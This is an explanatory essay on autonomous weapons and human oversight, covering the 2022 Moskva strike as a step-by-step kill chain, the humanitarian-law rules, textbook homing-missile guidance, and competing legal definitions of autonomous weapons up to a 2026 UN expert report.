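# Automated Weapons, General-Purpose AI and Human Oversight

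## The decisions in an attack and who can make them

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Many other weapons carry out part of an attack on their own. A guided missile, for instance, steers toward its target by rules its designers wrote. Armed forces have since added software that learned to recognise targets from large collections of examples. They have also begun to use general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to help staff sort intelligence and plan strikes.

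Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but disagree about how much human judgment and control an attack needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations want a ban before such weapons spread. The US government does not support one and argues that automated functions can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

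An attack consists of several decisions, and a person can make some of them while a machine makes others. Here, a "decision" is any point at which one of several possible outcomes becomes the actual one, whether because an officer weighed the matter or because a circuit closed.

### One attack, step by step

On 13 April 2022 a Ukrainian coastal battery fired two Neptune anti-ship missiles at the *Moskva*, the flagship cruiser of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The ship sank the next day. Russia's defence ministry blamed a fire that set off ammunition on board. The first official Russian statement to acknowledge a missile strike came in January 2026, when a Moscow military court convicted a Ukrainian commander in his absence. It gave the toll as 20 dead, 24 injured and eight missing. The court's press office soon deleted the statement, but the text survives in *Battleship in court* (2026), an article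 by the Russian news outlet Mediazona.

The Ukrainska Pravda newspaper article *Sinking the Moskva* (2022) reconstructs the Ukrainian side of the attack, largely from interviews with unnamed military sources. Those sources had reason to make the operation look good, so the details call for some caution, but the order of events is clear enough to follow.

The U.S. Air Force's 2021 *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a target found too late to include in the day's plan into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the kill chain.

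The first step is detection. At about 16:00 the battery's radar showed a large object about 120 kilometres from the shore. The radar normally reached about 18 kilometres. According to the newspaper's sources, it reached past the horizon this time because low cloud reflected its signal back down to the water. Detection establishes only that something is there and deserves a closer look. Commanders still influence this step beforehand by telling their staff what to search for and where.

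The next step is to identify the object. Air Force staff establish whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of ship or aircraft it is, and then, where possible, what it intends to do. The Ukrainian battery knew little about the object besides its size, and its operator reasoned that only one ship in that part of the Black Sea was so big. However, *The New Yorker* reported that Ukraine asked a NATO centre to confirm the coordinates, and *The New York Times* reported that a P-8 Poseidon patrol aircraft supplied them. Ukrainian sources complained that such stories exaggerate the allies' part. In either version, people identified the ship before the launch. They also had to keep track of it, since a force that loses sight of a moving target may have to identify it again.

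Selection is the decision whether to attack an object already identified as hostile, rather than another object or nothing, and with which weapon. One of Ukrainska Pravda's sources insisted that satellites had shown the *Moskva* all along and that the difficulty was reaching it. If so, Ukrainian forces had wanted to sink the ship long before the radar contact, but it only came within range on 13 April.

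Approval is the decision on whether the attack may go ahead. In the Air Force scheme it is part of the step named "target", in which staff check the attack against the law, the force's rules of engagement and a no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, and obtain permission. This can be the slowest step. The Neptune operator spent several minutes thinking and consulting before he gave the order.

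The launch determines when the attack happens and, with this weapon, seems to have ended the crew's influence over it. Two missiles were launched a short time apart, with a little more than six minutes to fly.

During those minutes the ship could move, so the missile needed a way to find it at the end of its flight. In homing, a sensor in the missile measures what lies ahead, and software or circuitry steers toward whatever fits its settings. Homing can therefore determine which object the missile hits, even when that seemed already decided. After the *Moskva* was struck, it made at full speed for the Boyko Towers, a group of large steel gas platforms. A Ukrainian intelligence source thought the cruiser was trying to shelter behind them, since a missile would hit a tower first. If that reading is right, the ship's officers were counting on a missile being unable to distinguish a platform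 from a cruiser.

The software in newer missiles determines more at this stage. *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, from the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, describes a weapon whose guidance software can find a specific ship from imprecise information about its position. According to Forces News, a British military news service, naval personnel tell this missile where the enemy fleet is and which ship to strike, and the missile does the rest. A person's choice before launch can thus range from a particular ship in a particular place to a ship of a certain kind somewhere in an area, and the software determines more when the choice is less specific.

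After impact, the warhead may still fail, and the attackers still have to judge whether the attack succeeded or needs repeating. Ukrainska Pravda's sources say that specialists who inspected the battery's missiles in March found the same faulty part in all of them, which would have kept them from detonating properly. After the April launch, the operators of Ukraine's Bayraktar drones declined to check whether the missiles had hit, because clouds would have blocked the drones' view from above and the Russians would have shot the drones down if they flew lower. The battery had to infer the result from the cruiser's sudden change of course and, later, the arrival of a tugboat from Crimea.

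### What the law asks at these steps

Humanitarian law, the international law of armed conflict, restricts what a force may attack and how. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) is a common reference for war at sea. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), government officials, Red Cross bodies and other experts drew it up as non-binding guidance, not as a treaty. Three of its rules come up often in arguments about autonomous weapons.

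The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. A warship is a military objective, but a merchant ship is a civilian object unless its conduct, such as directly helping the enemy's military action, makes it a military objective.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Proportionality is hardly a concern when the target is a cruiser alone on the open sea, but it becomes a serious one if the cruiser is beside a crowded ferry.

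The rule of precautions requires those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to take steps to respect the other two rules. They must gather what information they feasibly can, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The Neptune battery's first launches, in February 2022, show how the choice of method can make an attack less likely to succeed. The missiles had to cross the city of Odesa to reach three Russian landing ships, so the crew flew them at 120 metres instead of the usual five or six. This protected the city but made the missiles easier to detect, and Ukrainska Pravda's sources think the Russians saw them and shot most or all of them down.

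Automation most plainly strains the duty to cancel an attack. That duty matters in practice only while someone can learn that the situation has changed and still act on it. A battery commander can call off the attack at any point before launch. During a six-minute missile flight, a ferry could come into view, and whether anyone can respond depends on the missile's design.

Distinction can also depend on judgments that people made earlier. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that the users of an autonomous weapon must assess its likely effects in the place where they intend to use it, and that some uncertainty always remains. An officer who releases a homing missile near merchant ships is in effect vouching for how its sensor will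 tell one ship from another.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject describe a person's role with a metaphor from control engineering, the loop. *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) gives the usual definitions. A person is in the loop when the machine performs a task, then waits for human input before continuing. A person is on the loop when the machine can carry out the whole function alone but a human monitors it and can intervene. A person is out of the loop when the machine carries out the function and nobody can intervene.

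The attack on the *Moskva* had a person in the loop. An operator judged what the radar contact was, and no missile would have launched without the order. The Congressional Research Service also classes "fire and forget" missiles as having a person in the loop, because people have identified the target, even though nobody guides the missile after launch. "In the loop" therefore describes only the decision to engage a particular target. The same missile can steer itself to the ship without human involvement.

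The operator would instead be on the loop if software compared every radar contact with a stored description of a cruiser and launched a missile when the two matched, while the operator watched a screen with a stop control within reach. The difference is clearest when the operator does nothing, perhaps through distraction or doubt. The missile would still launch after a match, whereas with a person in the loop it would not.

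Without the stop control, or the radio link that carries its signal, the operator is out of the loop. The operator would also be out of the loop with a missile that circled over a stretch of sea, programmed to hit the first ship that matched a target description. People would still have chosen the area and the hours, written or approved the description, and launched the missile. In Blanchard and Bruun's account, people decide in advance on a type of target, and the weapon turns that general decision into a particular one during the attack.

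The same weapon system can move between these positions. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages targets that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages them independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend more on its settings, orders and rules of engagement than on anything built into it.

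### Three questions inside the word "AI"

Public debate tends to treat all of this as one worry about "AI weapons". In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue for dropping the term "AI" from the debate as far as possible, because a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another. Their working definition of AI includes the ability to learn from data, but they note that weapons able to select and engage targets have existed for decades, and many of those did not learn from data. Three questions help to separate the issues.

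One decision is the choice of target, which a person or the machine can make. A smoke alarm alerts somebody, who decides whether there is a fire worth fighting, while a sprinkler head opens by itself when the air around it gets hot enough. A simple sprinkler has no software, so even a very crude machine can act without a person. Scharre makes the same point about a toaster and a landmine. Both work by simple mechanical switches with nobody in the loop, though they differ in the harm they can do.

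Software also differs in where its behaviour comes from. Engineers may have written its rules by hand, or the software may have learned them from examples, which is called training. Scharre uses the example of a thermostat. A programmable one follows the schedule its owner typed in, and a learning one works out a schedule from the owner's habits. Both then control the heating without anyone's approval, and that is their only task.

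Systems also differ in whether they do one task or many. An email spam filter only sorts messages, while a chatbot can draft a letter, explain a contract or translate a menu. Developers usually train both kinds of system, so training alone does not make a system general.

The answer to one of these questions rarely settles the others. With a conventional guided missile, a person picks the target, and the software does one job by following rules that engineers wrote. A landmine has no trained software either, yet no person picks its victim. The Israeli system Lavender, which Wood and colleagues describe from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, is close to the reverse of a landmine. It scores people from patterns in their phone and social-media data and recommends some of them as targets, but it releases no weapon. Blanchard and Bruun mention a chatbot that an American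 company has advertised as an aid to choosing munitions, which combines a many-task model with a human decision. The questions are not fully independent, however, because today's many-task models are all trained, whereas narrow systems can be either trained or built from rules that engineers write.

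## Automated guidance: how a missile follows rules fixed in advance

An automated system carries out rules that its designers wrote in advance. Homing missiles are a good example because many follow the same one-line steering rule, and engineers have published its derivation.

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, date the first guided munitions to the Second World War. Armed forces used the early ones mostly in the air and under water, where a target can dodge in three dimensions. In 1953 engineers at a US Navy test station in California first successfully fired the Sidewinder, a small heat-seeking missile that one fighter aircraft launches at another. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, describes its first use in combat in September 1958, when Nationalist Chinese pilots shot down at least four Communist Chinese MiG-17s during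 the Taiwan Strait crisis. Laser-guided bombs were first used in the Vietnam War, and satellite positioning later made guided weapons even more accurate. About 6% of the munitions used in the 1990–91 Gulf War were precision-guided. By 2014, 96% of US strikes in Syria used such weapons, according to a press report that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite.

### Sensing, estimating and steering

An unguided rocket cannot change course after launch to correct for a gust of wind or a small aiming error. A homing missile corrects its path using measurements from its onboard sensor, the seeker. Palumbo's *Guest Editor's Introduction* (2010), which opens an engineering journal's issue on homing missiles, describes this process as a feedback loop.

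The loop begins with sensing. A passive seeker picks up energy that comes from the target, such as the heat of a jet engine. It transmits nothing, so the target's crew cannot detect the seeker, but it measures the target's direction and gives little information about distance or closing speed. A semi-active seeker picks up the reflection of a radar or laser beam that the launching aircraft, or someone nearby, points at the target. An active seeker has its own transmitter, which adds weight and needs power, so active homing usually begins only near the end of the flight, after another method has brought the missile close.

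These designs give people different amounts of influence. With semi-active homing, whoever points the beam largely determines which object the missile hits, and can keep doing so during the flight. An active missile needs no further input from its launcher once it has locked on.

The missile next has to estimate where the target is, because the raw measurements are noisy. For example, a radar echo flickers as different surfaces of an aircraft reflect the beam. Software called the guidance filter smooths out this noise. It typically uses its last estimate to predict where the target should be now, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and adjusts the estimate by an amount that depends on how noisy the sensor is.

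A formula called the guidance law then converts the estimate into a steering command, which the autopilot carries out by moving fins or firing thrusters. The missile's new position changes what the seeker measures, and the loop starts again, so the system can use each new measurement to correct earlier errors. Measurements also tend to improve as the missile nears its target, which is why Palumbo calls homing more accurate than any other form of missile guidance.

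### The steering rule

Sailors learn that if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two will collide. Missile designers use the same principle to cause a collision. The line of sight is the imaginary line from the missile to the target. If this line keeps pointing in the same direction while the distance falls, the missile will hit. If the line is turning, the missile is going to miss, and it should accelerate sideways in the direction of the turn.

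The most common guidance law, proportional navigation, specifies how hard:

commanded acceleration = N × closing speed × rate of turn of the line of sight

The designers choose N, usually between 3 and 5. Suppose N is 4, the missile and target are approaching each other at 800 metres per second, and the line of sight is turning at 0.02 radians (a little over one degree) per second. The command is 4 × 800 × 0.02 = 64 metres per second squared, or about 6.5 times the acceleration of gravity (6.5 g).

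Now suppose the target is 8 kilometres away, so impact is about ten seconds off. If neither missile nor target changed course, the missile would miss by about 1.6 kilometres. When the missile follows the rule, the line of sight turns more and more slowly. After five seconds, its rate of turn has fallen to 0.005 radians per second, a quarter of the starting value, and the commanded acceleration has fallen to 16 metres per second squared, or 1.6 g. The missile does most of its turning early and flies nearly straight at the end.

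The derivation in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) shows the reason. V is the closing speed, R is the distance to the target and ω is the rate at which the line of sight turns. As the distance shrinks, any existing turn speeds up at a rate of 2Vω/R, while the missile's sideways acceleration slows it at a rate of NVω/R. The net change is −(N − 2)Vω/R, so the turn dies away only if N is greater than 2. With a smaller N, the missile steers in the right direction but too weakly, and the line of sight swings faster as the target gets nearer.

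This calculation assumes that the target flies straight at constant speed and that the missile responds to each command instantly and perfectly. Real missiles respond with a delay, and the strength of the airframe limits how hard they can turn at low altitude. Even so, proportional navigation has been used for decades, partly because it requires so little information. The formula does not include what the target is or where it is going. Early Sidewinders applied a version of it with simple electronics. The seeker's mirror spun like a gyroscope, and the faster it had to turn to stay pointed at the heat source, the more voltage it needed. An amplified copy of that voltage moved the fins.

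### What a person has settled before launch

Some missiles, mostly short-range ones, lock on before launch. The seeker is already tracking an object when the operator fires, and homing begins at once. Before firing, the operator has chosen the target and had a chance to check that the seeker is tracking it. The remaining uncertainty is whether the seeker will stay on that object until impact.

Longer-range missiles often have to lock on after launch, because the target is beyond the seeker's reach or behind the horizon. The operator has a particular target in mind, but the missile receives a prediction of where that target will be. It flies toward the predicted position, sometimes with updates on the way, and its seeker then searches there. The prediction can be well off, since a warship at 30 knots covers more than five kilometres in six minutes, roughly the flight time of the Neptunes fired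 at the *Moskva*. The operator therefore chooses an intended target, a place to search and the signature that the seeker will accept. If two ships near that place have the accepted signature, the missile's settings determine which one it hits.

A missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a seeker, relying mainly on accelerometers. The simplest kind, according to *Guidance and Control*, a textbook chapter on weapon guidance, is a pendulum that swings back as the missile speeds up. The missile's computer adds up the accelerations over time to get the missile's speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance covered from the launch point. The person chooses only a place, so the missile is no use against an aircraft, and if a truck drives away from the coordinates, the missile hits the empty ground where the truck was parked. Decoys cannot divert it, however, so the outcome depends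 almost entirely on whether the person chose the right place and whether anything there changed during the flight.

Boulanin and Verbruggen use the term "fire-and-forget" for munitions that nobody can retarget or redirect in flight. A missile with a data link may lock on after launch and still take new instructions, while a semi-active missile requires someone to keep the beam on the target. BAE Systems, which makes guided weapons, argues that automation makes sense here because people cannot decide and communicate within the few seconds of the final approach. This is a good argument for automating the steering but a weaker one for automating the choice of target, which a person can often make minutes or hours earlier.

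### In what sense the missile decides

A homing missile makes many decisions, if closing a circuit counts as a decision. It turns left or right, and a missile that locks on after launch also ends up homing on one object rather than another. Most people would hesitate to say that it decides as its operator does, and a philosophical paper from the Second World War helps explain why.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked which machines could properly be called purposeful. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an unsuccessful device to predict where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They point out that a clock serves its owner's purpose, but no particular final state guides its movement. A gun can also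 serve a purpose, but someone can fire it at random. They call a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful because the gap between its present state and its goal controls what it does next.

On this account, purpose does not require freedom or understanding. Rosenblueth and colleagues state that a machine controlled by feedback is as deterministic as one without it. They also observe that a person who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink but not which muscles to contract. Similarly, the missile's operator chooses the cruiser, and the feedback loop works out the turns. Unlike the drinker, who can change their mind halfway, a fire-and-forget missile has no means of reconsidering its goal.

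The word "autonomous" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. In missile engineering, it means that the missile finds its assigned target by itself, whereas in the debate about autonomous weapons, it depends on who assigned the target. BAE Systems calls fire-and-forget capability "autonomous engagement" but acknowledges that the US Defense Department has long classed such weapons as semi-autonomous or not autonomous. Boulanin and Verbruggen note the same difference in usage, and mention only a few missiles that search an area for any target of a given type.

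### Why engineers can test the rule

British military doctrine once included predictability in its definition of an automated system. *JDP 0-30.2*, published by the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in 2017 and since archived, describes such a system as one that responds to its sensors by following predefined rules. It says that knowing those rules "means that its output is predictable".

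For proportional navigation this is largely justified. The rule has two measured inputs and one constant, so engineers can work out on paper where it fails. One such result is that N must exceed 2. Another concerns the dome that covers the seeker. The dome bends incoming radar waves slightly, by an amount that depends on the direction the seeker is pointing, so the target appears to move when the missile turns. Palumbo and colleagues show that this changes the effective value of N to N ÷ (1 + rNV/v), where r measures how quickly the bending varies with angle and v is the missile's own speed. If N is 3, r is 0.1 (which is fairly large) and the missile approaches head-on with a closing speed V of twice its own speed, the effective N is 3 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.9. That is below 2, so the guidance becomes unstable.

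Engineers have solved the full equations on paper only in special cases. For the rest, they simulate flights on a computer, changing one factor at a time. Palumbo and colleagues illustrate this method with a missile whose only error comes from the dome. The dome error harmed the homing more when the autopilot responded more slowly. Delay is a hazard for feedback systems in general. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already described a light-seeking machine that overshoots by more with each correction and finally misses.

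This kind of analysis can also warn of future failures. By the mid-1970s designers expected to face highly manoeuvrable aircraft, supersonic cruise missiles and ballistic warheads. Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques*, report that the predicted performance of these targets indicated that proportional navigation might not be adequate, and that engineers turned to newer guidance laws based on optimal control theory. Because proportional navigation is a fixed rule, engineers could foresee the problem from the expected changes in the targets.

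Engineers then check the calculations with firing trials. They use analysis, simulation and trials to establish an envelope, the range of distances, speeds, angles and conditions within which a launch is likely to succeed. This envelope holds for the conditions the engineers thought to include.

### Following the rule to the wrong object

A flare is a burning pellet that an aircraft drops to draw off heat-seeking missiles by putting a hotter source in the seeker's field of view. If the seeker switches to the flare, the line of sight runs from the missile to the flare, and the loop continues as before. The filter estimates the flare's motion, the formula gives the right acceleration to intercept it, and the fins deliver that acceleration. The missile misses the aircraft even though no component has malfunctioned.

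In the 1970s, the US Air Force tested flares against American heat-seeking missiles and a Soviet one, the Atoll. The Black Vault's *HAVE CARGO Captive Flight Tests, Phase III, Volume IV*, which summarises the declassified report, states that crews released one to three flares at a time and that the flares decoyed the missiles under most conditions. The report's preface, by the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD, 1974), discusses effectiveness only under the test conditions. That limit is sensible, since a different aircraft engine or flare could change the result.

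Designers responded to flares by adding rules. As *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* explains, a seeker can reject a source that heats up too quickly, or one that slows down too sharply after leaving the aircraft. It can also compare two bands of infrared light, because a flare and an engine give off different mixtures. Each rule relies on a fixed assumption about how flares behave, so it can fail against a flare that behaves differently.

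This seems to have happened to the AIM-9P, a Sidewinder model designed to reject flares. *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Palmer, 2012) reposts the recollections of an American veteran of a secret programme that flew Soviet-type fighters over Nevada. In a 1987 test, the missile ignored American flares and went straight for the target, but it went after Soviet flares, which were dirty and uneven and had a different burn time, brightness and spacing. This is one man's memory after 25 years, and he may have simplified it, but his explanation that the designers had built the missile to reject American flares is plausible.

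Like decoys, the sun, a bright cloud or warm ground can attract a heat-seeker. Young reports that the Sidewinder's kill rate was about 60% in testing and early combat. By the end of the 1965–68 American bombing campaign over North Vietnam, it had fallen to roughly 10–15%. The 1958 engagements took place at high altitude, where a jet engine stands out against cold air, and by chance no pilot fired toward the sun or a cloudy background. Over Vietnam, American aircraft flew lower to avoid anti-aircraft missiles, and at those altitudes heat-seekers often tracked heat from the ground.

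Guidance caused only part of the drop. Crews often fired from outside the envelope, rough handling damaged missiles before take-off, and North Vietnamese pilots had learned to turn sharply when they spotted a launch. In 1972 the US Navy did much better with improved missiles and better-trained crews, while the Air Force, which had a new model but less suitable training, still struggled to exceed 10%. A missile's reliability thus depended heavily on whether people used it under the conditions in which its rules worked.

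The British definition is correct if "output" means the steering command that follows from a given set of measurements. An engineer who had the seeker's readings from a flight over North Vietnam could have calculated how the missile would respond to them. But the pilot had to fire before those readings existed, and could not know which sources of heat would cross the seeker's view in the next few seconds. Predicting where the missile would end up required knowing the rule and also predicting the surroundings and the enemy's behaviour. A weapon can therefore be unpredictable in this sense even when all its rules are known.

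## Autonomy: when the weapon picks the target

On most definitions, a weapon is autonomous when its own sensors and software, or even a simple switch, determine which object it attacks. Some Sidewinder missiles fired over Vietnam homed in on warm ground, which nobody had chosen as a target. Specialists still do not call them autonomous weapons, because a pilot had picked out an enemy aircraft and fired at it.

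In practice, there can be little difference between a weapon that homes in on a target its crew chose and one that picks its own target. Suppose a crew locates an enemy cruiser and fires a homing missile at it. The next day the crew fires an identical missile into a stretch of sea, set to attack any cruiser its seeker finds. Both missiles steer the same way and carry the same warhead, but on the second day the crew has chosen only a type of ship, not a particular one.

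Governments and scholars have written several definitions of autonomous weapons, and they disagree about which weapons count. The definition matters because, in the United States, most weapons classed as autonomous need approval from senior officials, and a future treaty could restrict such weapons everywhere.

### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The current version is DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), commonly known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The definition does not mention AI or learning, and the directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force.

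An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. This arrangement puts a person "on the loop." DoD treats it as a kind of autonomous weapon, so an autonomous weapon still counts as one when an operator can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. On its own, it may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator decides which targets or groups to engage.

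DoD defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or a particular formation of tanks. If an officer orders an attack on the six tanks now crossing a certain bridge, the officer has selected a specific target group, and a missile that hits any one of them is semi-autonomous. An order to attack any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres selects only a type of target, which DoD expressly says is not enough.

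DoD also counts fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on after launch, provided the crew relies on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will have only the operator's selected targets in view when it switches on. The classification thus depends partly on how people use the missile. A crew that fires at a lone cruiser whose position it knows well easily meets the condition. The same crew may not meet it when firing at the cruiser across a busy shipping lane, using an hour-old report. Since procedures can make the right outcome likely but not certain, some weapons that DoD calls semi-autonomous will occasionally hit an object that nobody selected.

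DoD defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that its owners *intend* to use only against selected targets. A missile that can find any ship of a given class, but that a navy intends to fire only at ships it has already picked, seems to fit both definitions. In practice, DoD classifies such a weapon by its intended use. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review if its users don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode, and commanders may not start using it that way without specific approval.

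### The Red Cross definition and the meaning of "select"

In its latest wording, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention" (quoted in Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises the ICRC's account of how they work. Sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the weapon compares them with a target profile, a stored description of what to attack. Whoever activates the weapon knows the profile, but may not know which object will match it, or when.

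The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the American one. The main difference is that DoD also lists exceptions and defines a separate semi-autonomous category.

Both definitions rely on the verb "select", which Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points out has no agreed meaning. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles that match certain parameters, and the weapon finds one. If "selection" includes the operator's choice of category, people share in the selection, and no weapon of this kind selects targets entirely by itself. If it covers only finding a particular vehicle, the machine does all the selecting, but only because the definition leaves out the human part.

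Sari describes selection in NATO doctrine as a long process in which staff narrow a pool of candidate targets by applying one criterion after another, until commanders approve some of them for attack. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of that process, typically comparing one object with a stored profile. Sari concludes that definitions should focus less on the list of functions (identify, select, engage) and more on how operator and machine divide the work. This seems right, because the division varies by degrees. An order to strike "the cruiser at this position" leaves the weapon almost nothing to determine. "The largest ship in that formation" leaves it more, and "any warship in this bay" leaves it more still.

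Humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. An operator who has preselected a particular ship can verify it before launch, but one who has chosen only a category has no particular object to check until the weapon finds one. Sari argues that the duty therefore continues after activation and that nobody can fulfil it in full beforehand. The ICRC suggests that the operator must fulfil it before launch. If Sari is right, an operator who activates an autonomous weapon still has a legal duty that only the weapon, or somebody watching it, can carry out.

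### Definitions that ask for more

Some definitions set a much higher bar for autonomy. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "demanding view" and contrast it with the "standard view" that DoD and the ICRC share.

The best-known official example came from the British Ministry of Defence. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, which also defined automated systems, reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". If a commander wanted to keep supplies from reaching an enemy garrison, such a system would have to work out for itself whether to attack a bridge, attack the trucks or wait until dark. A weapon that compares radar echoes with a stored pattern does not meet this definition, even if it fires without human approval.

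The same document stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition to make that statement easy. They think a definition should not depend on whether the thing it describes exists yet. In 2022 the ministry replaced the document with one whose definition sets a somewhat lower bar, but the new document still says the country has no armed autonomous aircraft.

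Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a more elaborate definition in 2022. On their account, an autonomous weapon is an "artificial agent" that meets several conditions:

- It can "change its own internal states to achieve a given goal" in a changing environment, without direct intervention by another agent.
- It "may also" have some ability to change its own transition rules, again without another agent.
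- People deploy it for the purpose of exerting kinetic (that is, physical) force against an object or a human being.
- It can "identify, select or attack the target" without another agent's intervention.

An internal state is roughly what the system has stored at a given moment, such as a missile's current estimate of where its target is. The transition rules determine how it gets from one state to the next, such as the formula that updates the estimate. A missile that rewrote this formula in flight would be changing its transition rules, which is a form of learning. Taddeo and Blanchard add that an autonomous weapon can have a person in, on or out of the loop, and that it counts as lethal only if its goal is to use force against human beings.

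### Objections to both kinds

Lundgren and Wood reject both approaches. They think people need a definition in order to argue about which autonomous weapons are legal or acceptable, so a starting definition should be simple and reasonably accurate, and it should not settle those arguments in advance.

Lundgren and Wood mainly object that the standard view covers too much. It includes anti-radiation missiles (which home in on enemy radars), missile interceptors and landmines, although these weapons raise very different problems. Taken literally, the American wording could even cover a chatbot that picks foreign social-media users and posts messages tailored to them, since it selects and engages targets without further input. It could also cover a combat dog or, if an army is seen as a system made of systems, a soldier. They also object to the word "can", because a weapon with a broken seeker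 cannot select targets, so it would not meet the definition until it was repaired.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. DoD's Directive 3000.09 already excludes the chatbot, because it does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or to anything that is not a weapon system. Few officials would read "weapon system" to include a soldier, and a court would probably read "can" as referring to the weapon's design. Lundgren and Wood concede that the point about broken weapons may look like a quibble. The objection that the definition is too broad is more serious, but it matters mainly to people who want one set of rules for everything the definition covers. Lundgren and Wood accept that a broad definition is useful for stating basic norms.

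They have more objections to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. They think the word "agent" implies someone who can take responsibility for choices, which would limit the definition to science fiction. The restriction to kinetic force against physical things leaves out jamming and cyberattacks. The clause about purpose has odd results. A missile-armed autonomous drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its owners sent it only to observe, and would become one again if they switched it to attack in mid-flight. A driverless car would be an autonomous weapon for as long as an insurgent used it to ram the gate of a base.

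Their last objection concerns learning. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Lundgren and Wood argue that nobody could carry out this check on a weapon that may rewrite its own programming after deployment, because it could behave differently in the field than it did in testing. Including such rewriting in the definition of an autonomous weapon would therefore make all autonomous weapons illegal and settle the debate by definition.

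The argument is sound against a definition that requires learning. It is less convincing against Taddeo and Blanchard's, since they write that an autonomous weapon "may also" be able to change its rules. The only change they require is a change of internal state, and a homing missile's guidance filter changes state many times a second. If "agent" is merely a technical term for a system that behaves this way, the "or" in "identify, select or attack" means the definition would cover an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, which attacks on its own even though a person selected the target. The definition therefore covers either almost nothing or a very large number of missiles, depending on how one reads "agent", and this seems a worse fault than those on Lundgren and Wood's list.

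Lundgren and Wood's own proposal stays close to the standard view. They define an autonomous weapon as a machine-based weapon system that, when activated and working properly, can "identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". "Machine-based" excludes the dog and the soldier, and the condition about working properly deals with the broken seeker. The definition is deliberately very broad because they want users to add terms that suit their purpose, such as whether a weapon attacks people or equipment.

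### What the Geneva expert group adopted

The UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus, and paragraph 25 characterises the weapons it had spent years discussing. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari's article on the blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the main sentence. Under this wording, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together", and it "is capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with fatal results, without its operators intervening.

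The report is not binding, and the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the paragraph a "working characterization". Shortly before the group adopted it, he put on record how delegations had understood it. His remarks appear in an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software, which may contain errors.

According to the chair, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, so a weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. Delegations had proposed wording about purpose and function, but the group did not adopt it. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category by calling it an anti-vehicle weapon if it is capable of killing people when it engages a target by itself.

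The chair also explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous when commanders specify a set of potential targets, or the characteristics that targets should have, because the system itself determines which objects within that class it will attack. It is different if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that personnel have identified.

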